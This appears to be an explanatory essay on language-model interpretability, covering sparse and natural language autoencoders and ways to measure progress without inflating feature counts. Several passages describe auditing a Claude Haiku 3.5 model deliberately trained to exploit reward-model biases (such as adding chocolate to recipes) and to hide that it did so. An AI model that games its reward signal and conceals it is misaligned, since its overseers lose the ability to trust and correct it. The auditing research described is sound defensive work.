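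To find out why, they used an attribution graph, which estimates how much each latent contributes to a chosen output. Latents for "ends in 91" were active while Claude was still reading the problem, before it had called the tool. These latents later influenced the answer more than a latent for "ends in 92" that was active on the tool's output. Claude had apparently worked out the answer early and relied on that. Those few latents were enough to support this explanation, and the size of the dictionary mattered only because it had to include them.

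Autoencoders have also been tested on models with planted faults. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and had four teams investigate it without knowing the objective. Sparse autoencoders were among the available tools. Marks, who worked on the project, later noted that searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative. He reached a similar conclusion about using latents to remove the influence of gender from a classifier. Deleting gendered words also worked well, so the task was easier than it had seemed.

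### Explanations without a dictionary

In May 2026 Anthropic published an alternative to dictionaries of latents, the natural language autoencoder. Instead of a list of strengths, it turns an activation into a few short paragraphs of text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train it with two copies of the language model under study:

1. Train both copies on summaries written by Claude, so that the first learns to produce a summary from an activation and the second learns to produce an activation from a summary.
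2. Give the first copy new activations and have it write several descriptions of each.
3. Have the second copy rebuild the activation from each description alone.
4. Reward the first copy for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions, and train the second to reduce its squared error.

The trained autoencoders explained 60 to 80 per cent of the variance. They have no latents, so they have no dictionary size. In principle, they can describe any concept the model can put into words.

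Researchers used the method in the Opus 4.6 audit to find out why early versions sometimes answered English questions in other languages. In one case, the descriptions kept mentioning Russian long before the model wrote any. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training examples, and they found some in which somebody had translated the question into English but not the answer.

The descriptions also often include details that don't appear in the text, such as invented quotations, and the rate of these errors didn't fall during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur over several tokens and check them with other methods. Using the descriptions to monitor everything a model does is impractical because the first copy writes about 500 tokens for each activation. Latents and linear probes take much less compute to run.

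The strongest evidence for the method comes from an audit of a Claude Haiku 3.5 model with a planted motive. Researchers trained the model on documents about a fictional study, which claimed that reward models (the systems that score answers during training) share 52 biases. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because the study claimed that reward models prefer this. An AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to find the common cause of these habits.

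Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the agent, without access to the training data, succeeded in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts when it used the new method. Without the new method it succeeded in less than 3 per cent, even with other interpretability tools. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders didn't reliably improve the agent's success in any version of the test.

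The comparison wasn't completely fair. Both autoencoders were trained on general text, but the natural language autoencoder started as a copy of the altered model, so its weights already contained information about the fictional study. In earlier work, agents had succeeded with a sparse autoencoder whose training text included documents about the study. The researchers also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, after finding that the old rules undervalued it. This change may well have been justified, but it could favour the natural language autoencoder.

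The natural language autoencoder didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits the agent found, but it was better for connecting a habit to the hidden motive. Sparse autoencoder latents pointed to individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not to the idea of exploiting a reward model. An auditor could therefore list more correct findings and still miss the motive that explained them.

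### The argument against counts as a target

A count becomes a target when researchers treat a higher number as progress in itself. The argument against this runs as follows:

1. A count can rise without giving researchers any new information about the model.
2. Nobody knows the total, so the count doesn't show how much is missing.
3. A trivial feature adds as much to the count as an important one.
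4. Counts for different models or methods aren't comparable.
5. Researchers who aim for a higher count can therefore reach it without understanding the model any better.

Smith and colleagues describe a dictionary that shows how far a feature count can rise without new information. The construction works for any number of dimensions. For example, a dictionary for 4,096-dimensional activations could have 131,072 latents, of which 4,096 reconstruct the activations perfectly but are not interpretable. Each of the other 126,976 would activate on a particular pair of adjacent words. Almost 97 per cent of the dictionary would then pass a test of interpretability, although the reconstruction would depend entirely on the other 3 per cent.

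Reporting L0 would expose this trick, because thousands of latents would be active on every token. Real dictionaries are also much less extreme, and extra latents can add information, as the unmatched ones did when Leask and colleagues added them to a smaller GPT-2 dictionary. The first step is therefore correct about what can happen, but it doesn't show that a larger count never reflects more information.

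A growing list of features can be useful even if nobody knows how long the complete list would be, much as biologists learn from describing new species. But Marks believes that many people were excited about autoencoders because they hoped for "enumerative safety", a plan that depends on an exhaustive and accurate account of a model's computation. That plan needs some way to tell when the list is complete. Nobody can tell from the count alone whether the roughly 12 million live latents in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary cover most of the model's features or a tiny fraction of them.

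The audit is good evidence that features differ in importance, as is the finding that removing unstable GPT-2 latents did much less damage than removing stable ones. One could give latents different weights, and Smith and colleagues recommend weighting interpretability scores by how often each latent activates. In the dictionary above, if each token activated one word-pair latent and all 4,096 uninterpretable latents, the interpretable latents would get only about 0.02 per cent of the weight. But a latent active on one token in ten would count a million times as much as one active on one token in ten million, even if the rarer one represented an intention to deceive. The choice of weights depends on what the researcher wants to know.

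Counts are least meaningful for comparing different methods. Difference in means uses one direction per concept and outperformed dictionaries with thousands of latents. A natural language autoencoder has nothing to count. The Goodfire audit of neurons did have units to count, but the language model's designers had fixed their number. Comparing the counts of two sparse autoencoders for the same model is more reasonable, as long as the researchers control the other settings.

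### Counting under a fixed protocol

Defenders of counting can reply that most of these problems come from careless comparisons. Suppose researchers fix the model, layer, training text, L0 and test of interpretability, and prepare a list of concepts in advance. They can then measure

coverage = listed concepts with a matching latent ÷ all listed concepts

Checking a dictionary against a fixed list of concepts gives the count a known total. The search for named concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet used a similar method and found that larger dictionaries had latents for rarer concepts. Counts can therefore reflect real differences between dictionaries when the procedure stays the same.

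Researchers can also give important concepts more weight. Suppose a list has 98 ordinary concepts with a weight of 1 and two safety-related ones with a weight of 49 each:

| Dictionary | Ordinary concepts found | Safety-related concepts found | Coverage | Weighted coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98 | 0 | 98% | 50% |
| B | 60 | 2 | 62% | 81% |

Dictionary A ranks higher in an ordinary count of features but lower when the features are weighted. Choosing the weights still requires judgement, but other researchers can see them and disagree.

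Coverage is harder to inflate than a raw count, but it can be inflated. A team could add text about the listed concepts to the autoencoder's training data, which would improve coverage of those concepts but not of others. Keeping part of the list secret would address this. A larger dictionary also makes it more likely that a latent will match a concept by accident. Including some concepts that the model can't have learned would help measure how often this happens.

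The main limitation of measuring coverage is that people have to write the list of concepts. Coverage can show whether a dictionary includes the concepts they thought of, but autoencoders seem most useful for finding things nobody thought of. A dictionary could score well on the list and be poor at discovery, or the reverse.

### Other measures of progress

Chanin points out that autoencoder research advances through small comparisons, with each new design building on whichever one scored best before. A misleading score can therefore send a whole series of papers in the wrong direction. Each of the main alternatives to counting can mislead in its own way:

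| Measure | What a good score suggests | How to inflate it |
|---|---|---|
| Loss after substituting the reconstruction | The reconstruction keeps what the model needs for its predictions | Allow more active latents, or use a very weak baseline |
| Margin over random controls | Training contributed to the result | Choose a weak control |
| Agreement across seeds | The latents don't depend on the random start | Use similar starting weights, or favour rules that make the same mistake each time |
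| Prediction of unseen behaviour | The latents carry information about what the model will do | Choose behaviour that is obvious from the prompt |
| Finding planted faults | The method can reveal a real problem that somebody has hidden | Plant faults that are easy to find, or train the tool on the data that caused them |

The dictionary of word pairs would get a perfect score for substitution, since its reconstruction is exact. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* warns that improvements in reconstruction may be a poor guide to usefulness. Tests on artificial data by Korznikov and colleagues showed that reconstruction can also be a poor guide to how well a dictionary recovers features. Substitution is still worth measuring, because a dictionary that discards information the model uses can't fully explain the model's behaviour.

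A margin over random controls is easier to interpret when one takes into account how much room there was for improvement:

share of possible improvement = (score − control score) ÷ (1 − control score)

Ordinary autoencoders have an interpretability score of 0.90, compared with 0.87 for the best frozen control. Training therefore gained 0.03 of the 0.13 that separated the control from a perfect score, or about 23 per cent. This figure is less impressive than 0.90 but is a better measure of what training achieved.

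Finding the same features across random seeds does not prove that they are correct, since a method that ignored the model and always returned the same list of directions would also show perfect agreement.

Predicting behaviour comes closer to what most people want from interpretability. In the discussion of the DeepMind results, the participant who questioned the labels suggested using latents to predict what the model would do, such as whether it would refuse a request after reading only part of it. These predictions would be checked against the model's own behaviour, so its concepts wouldn't need to match human ones. But they would also have to be compared with predictions based on the text alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given the full text would probably do well on all the tests they used to track the progress of their descriptions. If reading the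 prompt gives 90 per cent accuracy and adding latents gives 91, the latents have contributed one percentage point.

Planted faults are the most direct test of whether a method helps an auditor, because the researchers know the answer and adding latents doesn't by itself improve the score. Results so far leave much room for improvement. An agent with a 12 per cent chance of success per attempt would have about a 72 per cent chance of finding the motive at least once in ten independent attempts, compared with about 26 per cent for an agent with a 3 per cent chance. Somebody would still have to recognise the correct report among the ten, so auditors should also examine models without a planted fault to measure how often they report one that isn't there.

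A planted fault may be easier or harder to find than one that arises by accident. In the reward-model audit, an agent that could search only the text from the model's first stage of training often found the fictional study almost immediately, and natural language autoencoders gave it no advantage beyond that. Published tests also become less reliable with time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it had no knowledge of the original game, but the answer may be in later models' training data.
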